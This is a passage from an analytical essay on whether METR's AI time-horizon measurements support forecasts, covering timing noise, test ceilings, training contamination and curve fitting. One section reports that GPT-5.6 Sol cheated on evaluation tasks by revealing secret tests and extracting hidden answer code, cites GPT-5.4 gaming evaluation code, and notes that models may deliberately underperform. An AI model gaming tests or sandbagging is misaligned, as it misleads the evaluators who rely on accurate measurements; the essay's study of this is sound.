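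The same error affects the recent trend more. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the best measured horizon rose from about one hour to about 12. If the first figure is right but the second is three times too high, the doubling time is 160 days rather than 89. Tom Cunningham's concern that METR has mostly estimated the lengths of its long tasks is therefore serious for the speed-up of 2025 but minor for the long-run trend. As measured, growth since 2024 is 2.3 times as fast as the long-run rate. Correcting both rates for the threefold error reduces that to 1.5 times.

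Removing the error changes the forecast a great deal, because it lowers the starting horizon as well as the growth rate. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every 89 days reaches one working month in 11 months. A four-hour horizon that doubles every 160 days takes 28 months. Slower growth accounts for more than twelve of the 17 extra months, and the shorter starting horizon accounts for the rest. The agency that was too late to build its testing centre would have ten months to spare. Even so, the horizon would still quadruple in less than a year. The last horizon would have to be 12 times too high for error to account for all the growth.

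The evidence about METR's long tasks is mixed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the recorded human completion times are too short. METR averages only successful attempts, and on many of the longer tasks people fail more than half the time. The people who gave up may be those who would have needed the most time. If so, AI systems are improving faster than the trend line indicates.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that the recorded times for timed tasks are too short, while the times for estimated tasks are more likely to be too long. The recorded times are too short because METR let people drop tasks on which they were making no progress and mostly stopped them after eight hours. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under timed conditions, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and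 it paid both of them more if that number was higher. METR's data give 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 hours for the hard version. Because the estimated tasks tend to be the harder ones, the two errors together would make progress look faster than it was.

When the contributor repeated METR's original analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the forecast barely changed. A likely reason is that the AI systems of the time almost never succeeded on those tasks, so the tasks' exact lengths hardly affected the fitted curves. The contributor warned that this might not hold for the next year's systems. The strongest systems now have horizons of 12 hours or more, a range in which METR has very few human timings.

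The timing error on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of open-source software problems, is an example of an error that exaggerates growth. Annotators sorted the problems into bands by how long they expected an engineer to need. For the band under 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues used a typical time of 3.9 minutes, but contractors who were given four of these problems took 33 minutes on average. For the band from one to four hours, the typical time was 120 minutes and the contractors averaged 132, so the annotators were about right. Weaker systems mostly solve easy problems, so their horizons came out far too short. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, both from 2024, the horizon grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified but only sixfold on METR's own tasks. It is unclear how much of this gap the timing error explains, because METR timed only six of the benchmark's problems.

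### Noise in the task lengths

Errors in task length can distort the measured growth rate even if overestimates are as common as underestimates. Some of the tasks at the top of METR's scale are there only because someone overestimated their length. A task recorded at 25 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 12-hour task than an underestimated 50-hour one, because METR's suite has no tasks near 50 hours. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR concludes that most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, and that this probably raises the measured horizons of the strongest systems.

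METR measured the noise by comparing different people's times for the same task, and by comparing researchers' estimates with timings it collected later. On a natural-logarithm scale, the standard deviation is 0.78 for one timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate, which gives METR's factors of three and four. Averaging over attempts reduces the noise for timed tasks, but estimates have no such averaging. With four successful attempts, the standard deviation halves, and 80% of task lengths should be within a factor of 1.7 of the truth.

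METR cannot take the noise out, because nobody knows the true lengths. It can add more noise and see what happens. The technique is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", and METR applied it in three steps:

1. Multiply the task lengths by random factors. The variance of these factors is λ times the variance of the noise already in the data, so λ = 1 adds as much noise again. METR made 200 altered datasets for each value of λ.
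2. Recalculate the horizon for every dataset and fit the curve: horizon with added noise = measured horizon × e^(bλ).
3. Set λ to −1, which stands for data without any noise. This gives: noise-free horizon = measured horizon × e^(−b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowers the estimated horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a fall of 36%. Here b is about 0.45, which means that adding as much noise as the data already contain raises the estimated horizon by about 57% on average. The method assumes that removing the existing noise would divide the estimate by 1.57.

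The correction is very uncertain because it extends a curve into a region where there can be no data. When METR added as much noise as the data already contained, 95% of the results lay between no change and an increase of 150%. METR therefore cannot rule out any reduction between zero and about 60%. A cruder check, which treats every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, gives a smaller effect, lowering recent systems' horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also combined SIMEX with three other success curves, and the corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. These agree more closely than the uncorrected horizons, but they all depend on the same assumptions about the noise.

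The correction makes little difference to the 50% horizon for systems older than Claude Opus 4.5, so it lowers only the end of the trend line.

Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, has little effect as a shift in level. It removes 0.65 doublings, which is about two months of growth at 89 days per doubling or four and a half months at 207. The cut has a larger effect on a growth rate measured over the last year. A year before Opus 4.6 came out, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. The horizon then doubled 3.6 times using the higher figure for Opus 4.6, or 2.9 times using the lower one, so the cut lengthens that year's doubling time by about a fifth, from roughly 100 days to 120. Since GPT-2, the horizon has doubled more than 14 times, so the same cut lengthens the doubling time over the whole period by only 5%.

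In a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6 and uses the last year's growth rate, both the starting point and the rate change. The one-month milestone moves from about 12.5 months away to 17.5, and the agency's testing centre would be almost ready in time.

Earlier the same month, METR made a correction to its curve fitting that followed a similar pattern. When choosing h and β, its program subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit, which made every success curve a little too flat. Most tasks in the test are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so a flatter curve through the same results falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak system, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length. The mistake therefore overstated the horizons of strong systems, understated those of weak ones and exaggerated the growth between them. Lowering the latest horizon by 20%, the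 largest correction, makes a doubling time measured over the last year about 9% longer.

Failures on very easy tasks can still flatten the fitted curve. As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its measured horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Without the easy failures, the best-fitting curve is steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length, and METR's suite has too few long tasks to constrain it. Only Opus 4.6's horizon changed substantially, so this too mainly affects the end of the trend line.

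### A different set of tasks

The doubling time also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A 12-hour horizon is 3.8 doublings short of the target, so with no change in the AI systems, the projected date for reaching the target moves two and a half months earlier.

The long-run figure stayed at 196 or 197 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest systems. METR says the recent trend changed because the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks that would have kept that range the same.

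A forecaster could have found the recent speed-up in METR's earlier data by starting the trend line in 2024, though some readers took it as news when the new figures came out. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reported that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and called the faster progress the most relevant news in METR's update. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling time of 110 days, and the old suite had already given 109 days for the period since 2024.

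METR changed its testing software when it changed its tasks. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes with the old and 270 with the new. Measured growth between the two systems was therefore 31-fold with the old software and 45-fold with the new. Part of that difference is chance variation between runs, although METR found that GPT-4o and o3 performed significantly better with the old software. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the change in tasks and to random noise.

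Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts a number on the difference between the suites. This single-author preprint takes seven systems that METR measured on both and fits a straight line:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope b is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor and the growth rate stays the same. Costa estimates b at 1.206, so five doublings on the old suite become about six on the new one. Dividing the old doubling times of 165 and 109 days by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to METR's new figures of 131 and 89. This comparison checks the arithmetic but is not independent support, because Costa uses METR's measurements.

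Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so it only just excludes 1, and leaving out one system at a time gives estimates from 1.126 to 1.275. If the real slope is 1.206, a sample like this one would detect a difference from 1 only 63% of the time. Costa calculates that it would take about 31 systems to detect a slope of 1.1 reliably. Mistaking a slope of 1.1 for 1 would change a forecast wait by about a tenth. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, and noise in them tends to lower the estimated slope.

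Whenever a benchmark changes, Costa recommends measuring the same set of systems on both versions, with systems that span the whole range of the old test. Comparing results with other organisations' tests would also help, but there are few such tests. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit of the public record, 52 come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. An error in the growth rate specific to METR's tasks could therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

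### Hours of work and difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Even perfect timings would not remove this flat range. In their main model, they infer each task's difficulty from which AI systems complete it, and use a single flexible curve to convert human time into expected difficulty. When they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, this model did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures they used.

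Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their new horizon estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the curved and straight versions give nearly the same success rates, so the correction mainly affects the middle of the trend line.

Fixed overheads may partly explain the flat range. Kwa and colleagues report that METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on 5- to 15-minute tasks, people often spent 25–75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The recorded times for these tasks therefore depend partly on the testing procedure, not only on how hard the task is.

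Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's chart tracks ability well. Besides horizons, their model gives each system an ability score, the number that best predicts its successes across all the tasks. When rescaled to fit METR's chart, these scores matched it almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and visibly more closely than the model's own horizons did. The chart's steady rise is therefore good evidence that ability has risen steadily. It is weaker evidence that the length of task AI systems can complete has doubled at a steady rate, because ability scores are not measured in hours.

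A forecaster needs the horizon in hours because the target is a 167-hour horizon. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between time and difficulty may not stay straight for longer tasks. Going from a 12-hour horizon to the target takes 3.8 doublings, 1.3 of them below 30 hours and 2.5 above. At 207 days per doubling, that would take 2.2 years. If each doubling above 30 hours requires twice as much added ability as one below, it would take 3.6 years, and if each requires half as much, 1.4 years. These two cases are illustrations, but a forecaster could not learn which is closer to the truth by measuring today's systems more precisely on today's tasks.

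### Training on similar tasks

Developers may also train their systems on tasks like METR's. If this raises scores by more over time, which is plausible, the measured growth rate will be too high. The HCAST contributor points out that later systems' training data can only contain more of the test's tasks than earlier systems' data did. Some of the tasks are no older than GPT-4o, the model where the faster trend seems to begin.

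Suppose training on similar tasks inflates the horizon by a further factor of 1.5 every year. That adds 0.58 doublings a year to the measured growth. A measured doubling time of 89 days would then mean a real one of 104 days, and a measured 207 days would mean a real 310. The error is larger when growth is slower because the same yearly inflation makes up more of the measured growth.

METR accepts the general concern. In its reply to critics, it says that developers can turn any automatically graded task into a training exercise, and that they train extensively this way. To avoid overstating real-world performance at all, METR would have to write tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, which it considers hard.

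METR has a stronger answer to the concern that developers had direct exposure to its tasks. The contributor repeated the analysis with only the HCAST tasks that METR had kept fully private, and the forecast for a month-long horizon moved to mid-2039. In the discussion below *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's researchers replied that this had also removed the tasks lasting only seconds, and with them every system from before 2023. The smaller task set and shorter period made the error bars about seven times wider. METR had also kept the short tasks private, and when its researchers restored them, they got a doubling time of roughly eight months. The contributor then revised the forecast to mid-2030. Eight months is about 17% longer than 207 days, so tasks that developers could have seen do not explain most of the long-run trend. However, "fully private"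 means only that METR knows of no leak.

The case of Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to judge. Its measured horizon depends heavily on a few public machine-learning problems. METR ran some simple checks and found no sign that the system had memorised them. These are optimisation problems, and METR also notes that Opus 4.6 seems to be good at such problems in general.

The system may still have trained on similar problems, just as a student can practise for an exam without seeing the questions. Whether this training causes an error depends on what the forecast is about. If it makes the system better at all kinds of optimisation work, the gain is real, and the horizon should include it. If it helps only with short, automatically graded problems, the measured growth overstates progress on everything else.

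METR also estimated Opus 4.6's horizon from the private tasks alone with the noise correction applied, and got 5 hours 20 minutes. If the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at about one hour, the doubling time over the year between the two models is close to 150 days rather than 100, and the one-month milestone is about two years away instead of one.

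## When systems outgrow the test

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 range from about 5 to 12 hours, depending on the correction. The confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate is far wider, at 5 to 66 hours, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a system can solve and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. It was close to the test ceiling, the level above which a test has too few hard tasks to measure a system.

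In METR's formula for the success curve, a longer horizon h raises the predicted chance of success on every task. If a system succeeds at everything, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so the best-fitting horizon is infinite. Failures on long tasks make the estimate finite, but when there are only a few failures, the estimate depends on those few. The results then can't rule out a very long horizon, but they can still rule out a short one, because a system with a short horizon would have failed more often.

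Easy tasks add little to an estimate of h. For a logistic curve of known steepness, the information one attempt gives about h is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is greatest when p is one half. According to a critical forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes and 94% of the time on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. An attempt at one of the shorter tasks therefore gives about a thirteenth as much information as an attempt at a task the system solves half the time, and an attempt at one of the longer tasks gives less than a quarter as much.

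Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR added some in Time Horizon 1.1, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, which came out a few weeks later, the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considers measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

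A lower bound on the horizon is an upper bound on the wait, for any given doubling time. From 16 hours, the 167-hour target is at most 3.4 doublings away, which is 10 months at 89 days per doubling and 23 months at 207. The ends of the interval give these waits:

| Real horizon | Wait at 89 days per doubling | Wait at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 13 months | 29 months |
| 16 hours | 10 months | 23 months |
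| 55 hours | 5 months | 11 months |

The agency whose testing centre takes 18 months to build is late in every case in the middle column. In the last column, it could wait 11 months to start, or it could already be seven months late. The agency can learn from a lower bound that it must start now, but not that it has time to wait.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

A month later METR ran into a different problem when GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on some tasks. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from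 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

METR normally runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, human reviewers check them, and a run with cheating counts as a failure. For Sol, METR also calculated the horizon under two other rules for scoring runs with cheating. The last column is calculated from those results.

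| Runs with cheating count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Wait for 167 hours at 89 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 11 months |
| nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | under 4 months |
| successes | over 270 hours | not given | none |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is unknown because it took a shortcut. Counting the run as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs avoids both problems but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval rises to more than five years of full-time work.

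The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, more than twice METR's tenfold allowance, and the difference comes entirely from one scoring rule. It amounts to 4.6 doublings, or about 13 months of growth at 89 days per doubling and 18 months at four months per doubling. The same rule seems to have mattered much less for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news summary credited to Smith, puts the model's horizon at 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits counted, a factor of 2.3.

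METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion as evidence that the trend has continued, because it was partly based on the trend.

METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on prompts and the exact wording of instructions, so two organisations could give the same model the same tasks and get different horizons. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may deliberately underperform on some tests, which would make a measured horizon too short rather than too long.

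### Why the tolerance table stops working

To use the table of tolerable factors, a planner needs a rough idea of how large the error could be. METR could measure the gap between contractors and maintainers. But when a system is above the test ceiling, the results set no upper limit on its real horizon, so the planner has no factor to compare with the table.

Because the error affects only the newest systems, it also changes the slope. A forecaster who plots each "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours will see the trend flatten, even if growth hasn't slowed. One who leaves those systems out and fits a line to the older ones is assuming that the old growth rate has continued. Statistical methods for lower bounds avoid the false slowdown, but they can't recover how far above the bound each system is.

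If the real horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every 89 days, it reaches about 275 hours after a year. If it doubles every 207 days, it reaches 54 hours, and if progress stops, it stays at 16. In all three cases, METR's 228 tasks could support a result no more precise than "at least 16 hours". In the first case, AI systems would have passed the one-month milestone two months before the end of the year without any change in the reported result.

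### Demanding more than 50% success

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls the worry about the ceiling a distraction. He argues that it arises only because METR's main figure requires just 50% success, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% and more at 95%.

Naam is right that using the 80% horizon helps for a while. He gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours, a length at which METR has more tasks. Four hours is two doublings below 16, so the stricter standard postpones the problem by about six months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or 14 months if it doubles every 207. But METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect system can score no higher than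 99%.

### The price of longer tasks

The direct remedy is to write longer tasks, but each doubling of their length extends the test's useful life by only one doubling time. Extending the ceiling from 16 hours to 64 gives METR six months at the 89-day rate. Such a gain can disappear quickly. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, and a METR researcher says in the discussion below the *bigger boat* post that AI systems seem to have partly saturated it during development. In one task, Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. The researcher adds that these tasks are less representative of the existing suite, so success on them doesn't translate directly into a longer horizon.

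Timing people on long tasks is harder still. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to METR's human attempts and finds that people would complete only 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of month-long ones. At 22%, getting four successful timings of one 16-hour task would take about 18 attempts. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, that is about 290 hours of paid work, more than a tenth of what METR needed for its first suite. For a month-long task, four successes would take more than 130 attempts. METR considers the people it timed poorly motivated on long tasks, so better incentives might reduce the number of attempts needed.

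Timing people on tasks takes researchers' time as well as money. A commenter on the *bigger boat* post says that the incomplete human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench already took several researcher-years. The commenter expects tasks to get exponentially harder to make and time as they get longer, and also less realistic, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. One alternative is to have AI systems estimate the difficulty of a task, after calibrating them on tasks with known human times. This avoids timing people on each new task, but errors in the estimates become errors in the horizon.

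METR raised the ceiling in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America reports that the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

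If a working week is 40 hours, the one-month target is 2.1 doublings away. AI systems would reach it around April 2027 at the new rate, or November 2027 at 207 days per doubling, counting from Astra's release in September 2026. An agency that started its 18-month centre that September would be late either way, so this measurement could settle a decision that the Mythos Preview result left open. But a modest error would be enough to reopen that decision. If the real horizon is below about 27 hours and doubles every 207 days, the centre would be ready in time.

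For one of the update's judgment tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Scores on such a task have plenty of room to rise, but while every system fails, the task gives no more information about growth than one that every system passes.

METR (2026) used a much smaller test for Claude Opus 5.5. According to its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. Five tasks are far too few to fit a success curve like the one behind METR's chart.

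### Measuring real work

Real work has no ceiling, since there is always a harder project, but it also has no fixed set of tasks. METR ran trials that compared software developers' speed with and without AI, and it now considers the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up, so the results probably understated the benefit. Many also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

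Companies can instead record how often their own agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, success on its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the work stayed comparable, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But researchers may hand over different work as agents improve, and success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. The figures are also OpenAI's own estimates.

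### Other units of capability

A forecaster can also use an index score instead of hours. Epoch AI's index still separates the newest systems. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To forecast a 167-hour milestone, however, the forecaster has to convert the score back into hours, using a ratio that comes from systems below the old ceiling. Naam describes one such estimate by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's internal index to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. That is close to METR's working week, which is mild evidence that the conversion still holds.

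METR has also tried measuring AI capability in dollars, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with up to $10,000 per run, and got horizons between $0 and $3,300. The score is the size of the improvement, so a system can't run out of tasks in the usual way. The human baseline is the weak point, because METR's figure of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. METR calls the figure very uncertain.

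Harder benchmarks also leave room for models to improve, but most lack a history of scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on its test of work in fields such as chip design, law and biology. A forecaster would need older models' scores to draw a trend, and would have to define the milestone as a percentage score to estimate a date from that trend.

Changing how the time horizon is defined can move the projected date by years. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human workers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months and, if the trend continues, reaches one month of work in December 2026. The 50% horizon's trend over the same period reaches that length in November 2030. Much of the difference comes from the low human success rates on long tasks, the part of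 its human data that METR trusts least.

Other units can reveal a change of pace that a saturated test would hide. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models stronger than any public one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, those scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR's best estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. Almost nobody outside the company has seen the scores, so other forecasters can't check the estimate or update it when the next model arrives.

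## Whether growth will keep its pace

Even if METR could measure every AI system's time horizon exactly, a forecaster would still have to choose a curve to extend past the last point, and more than one curve fits the past data. Longer tasks and better human timings reduce measurement error, but they do little to show which curve will hold. That uncertainty shrinks only as new systems arrive.

The formula for the milestone date assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes D and each later one takes g times as long as the one before. Then N doublings take

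D × (1 − g^N) / (1 − g)

Growth speeds up if g is below 1 and slows down if g is above 1. As g approaches 1, the formula becomes D × N. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon, roughly the working week Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra, and the first doubling takes four months. The distant target is 125 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

| Each doubling takes | Wait for one month of work (2.1 doublings) | Wait for 125 years of work (12.6 doublings) |
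|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 7.8 months | 2.5 years |
| the same time | 8.2 months | 4.2 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 8.7 months | 7.8 years |

For the one-month target, the three waits differ by less than a month, and the agency that needs 18 months to build its testing centre would finish late in all three cases. The longest wait for the 125-year target is three times the shortest.

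### Four curves through the same points

Jonas Moss tested how much METR's data reveal about the shape of the curve. His reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, uses a model that exam designers have relied on since the 1960s. Each AI system has an ability θ. Each task has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones:

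P(success) = σ( a × (θ − b) )

In this model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it, plus a random amount for each task. A system's 50% horizon is the task length at which average difficulty equals the system's ability. If ability rises linearly over time, so does the logarithm of the horizon, and the horizon therefore grows exponentially.

Moss fitted four curves for ability to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The dates below are his averages for a 50% success rate, with 95% intervals in brackets.

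| Curve for ability | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | could be slower or faster; comes out faster | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
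| Saturating | levels off | almost never | almost never |

All four curves fit about equally well. Moss scored them on how well they predict results left out of the fitting, and the scores differ by only about six points, which is too little to prefer one. He also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date, but the data hardly changed the date he had assumed.

The intervals in the table don't include uncertainty about which curve is correct. With the straight line, the interval for the 125-year target spans 28 months, but switching to the quadratic moves the central date by 31 months.

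Moss probably counts more hours in a month than METR, which uses 167 working hours. On his straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, so at that rate AI systems would reach 167 hours around September 2027, a year before the date in the table. Using a calendar month of about 730 hours would account for most of the difference.

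In the comments on the post, a METR researcher pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores differed by at most about three points. The older models add a visible bend that none of the smooth curves follows well. Two straight lines that meet at the bend might fit better, but Moss did not try them. Such a fit would also be harder to forecast from, because a growth rate that has changed once can change again.

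Moss's dates for 80% success show how a wrong curve differs from a constant-factor error. He gives one date for a task of average difficulty and a later one for a task picked at random, the stricter standard. With the straight line, the stricter standard delays the one-month milestone by 20 months and the 125-year milestone also by 20 months. Under that standard, changing from the straight line to the quadratic brings the first date forward by 21 months and the second by 44. (Moss first thought that METR's own 80% figures used the easier standard. METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to the stricter one, and he withdrew the claim.)

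### Reasons to expect slower growth

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

h = γ × σ( δ₁ × d + δ₂ )

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, falls in June 2025. The mean squared error is 27 for this curve and 340 for METR's exponential, so their typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes.

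That comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. When the fit is in minutes, errors on the early models barely affect it. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 30, but its squared error is less than 1. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% gives a squared error of 144. The S-curve therefore mostly describes the models of 2024 and 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and they present the plateau as a plausible alternative without claiming to refute METR.

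The fitted curve can also be tested against later models. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit places in June 2025. The best horizon then was about an hour and three quarters by METR's scores, so the curve's ceiling is around three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a measured horizon of 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, five hours, is above that ceiling.

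The paper's main model multiplies an AI system's base capability by a term for reasoning, the training that teaches a system to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model gives much the same horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026, then flattens. A 207-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour gives about five hours for that July, and a curve at this stage can do little more than double before it reaches its ceiling. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon really was about a working week in September, it had far exceeded this ceiling too.

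The argument for a plateau still holds even though these ceilings proved wrong, because refitting an S-curve to newer data can give a higher one. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and levels off only after the last inflection point. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of technologies, each taking over as the previous one runs out, and it would end when the next one did not appear.

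But in the same proof, the growth rate falls steadily from the first inflection point to the last, because fewer and fewer parts are still growing. METR's measured doubling time has become shorter since 2023, which the model can explain only by the arrival of a large new part, as happened with reasoning. The main question is whether another breakthrough of that size is coming, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology.

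The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a related reason for expecting growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If that spending takes up 5% of a developer's computing budget, it can grow tenfold before it reaches half, but after that it can grow only slightly faster than the budget itself. The slowdown has not shown up yet. According to Faisal, METR's November 2026 update still has the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

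### A slowdown in computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put dates on what would happen if computing power grew more slowly. They begin with two assumptions:

- The time horizon depends on training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute. Ideas may become harder to find over time, so a constant rate of improvement requires steadily growing experiments.

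Under the second assumption, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple, λ/β, of the growth rate of compute. If the horizon is also a power function of effective compute, with exponent γ, then

growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles the doubling time.

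Whitfill and colleagues checked the power function by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the algorithms within each family are nearly the same. The horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. The line levels off a little at the top, and the researchers do not consider two families decisive.

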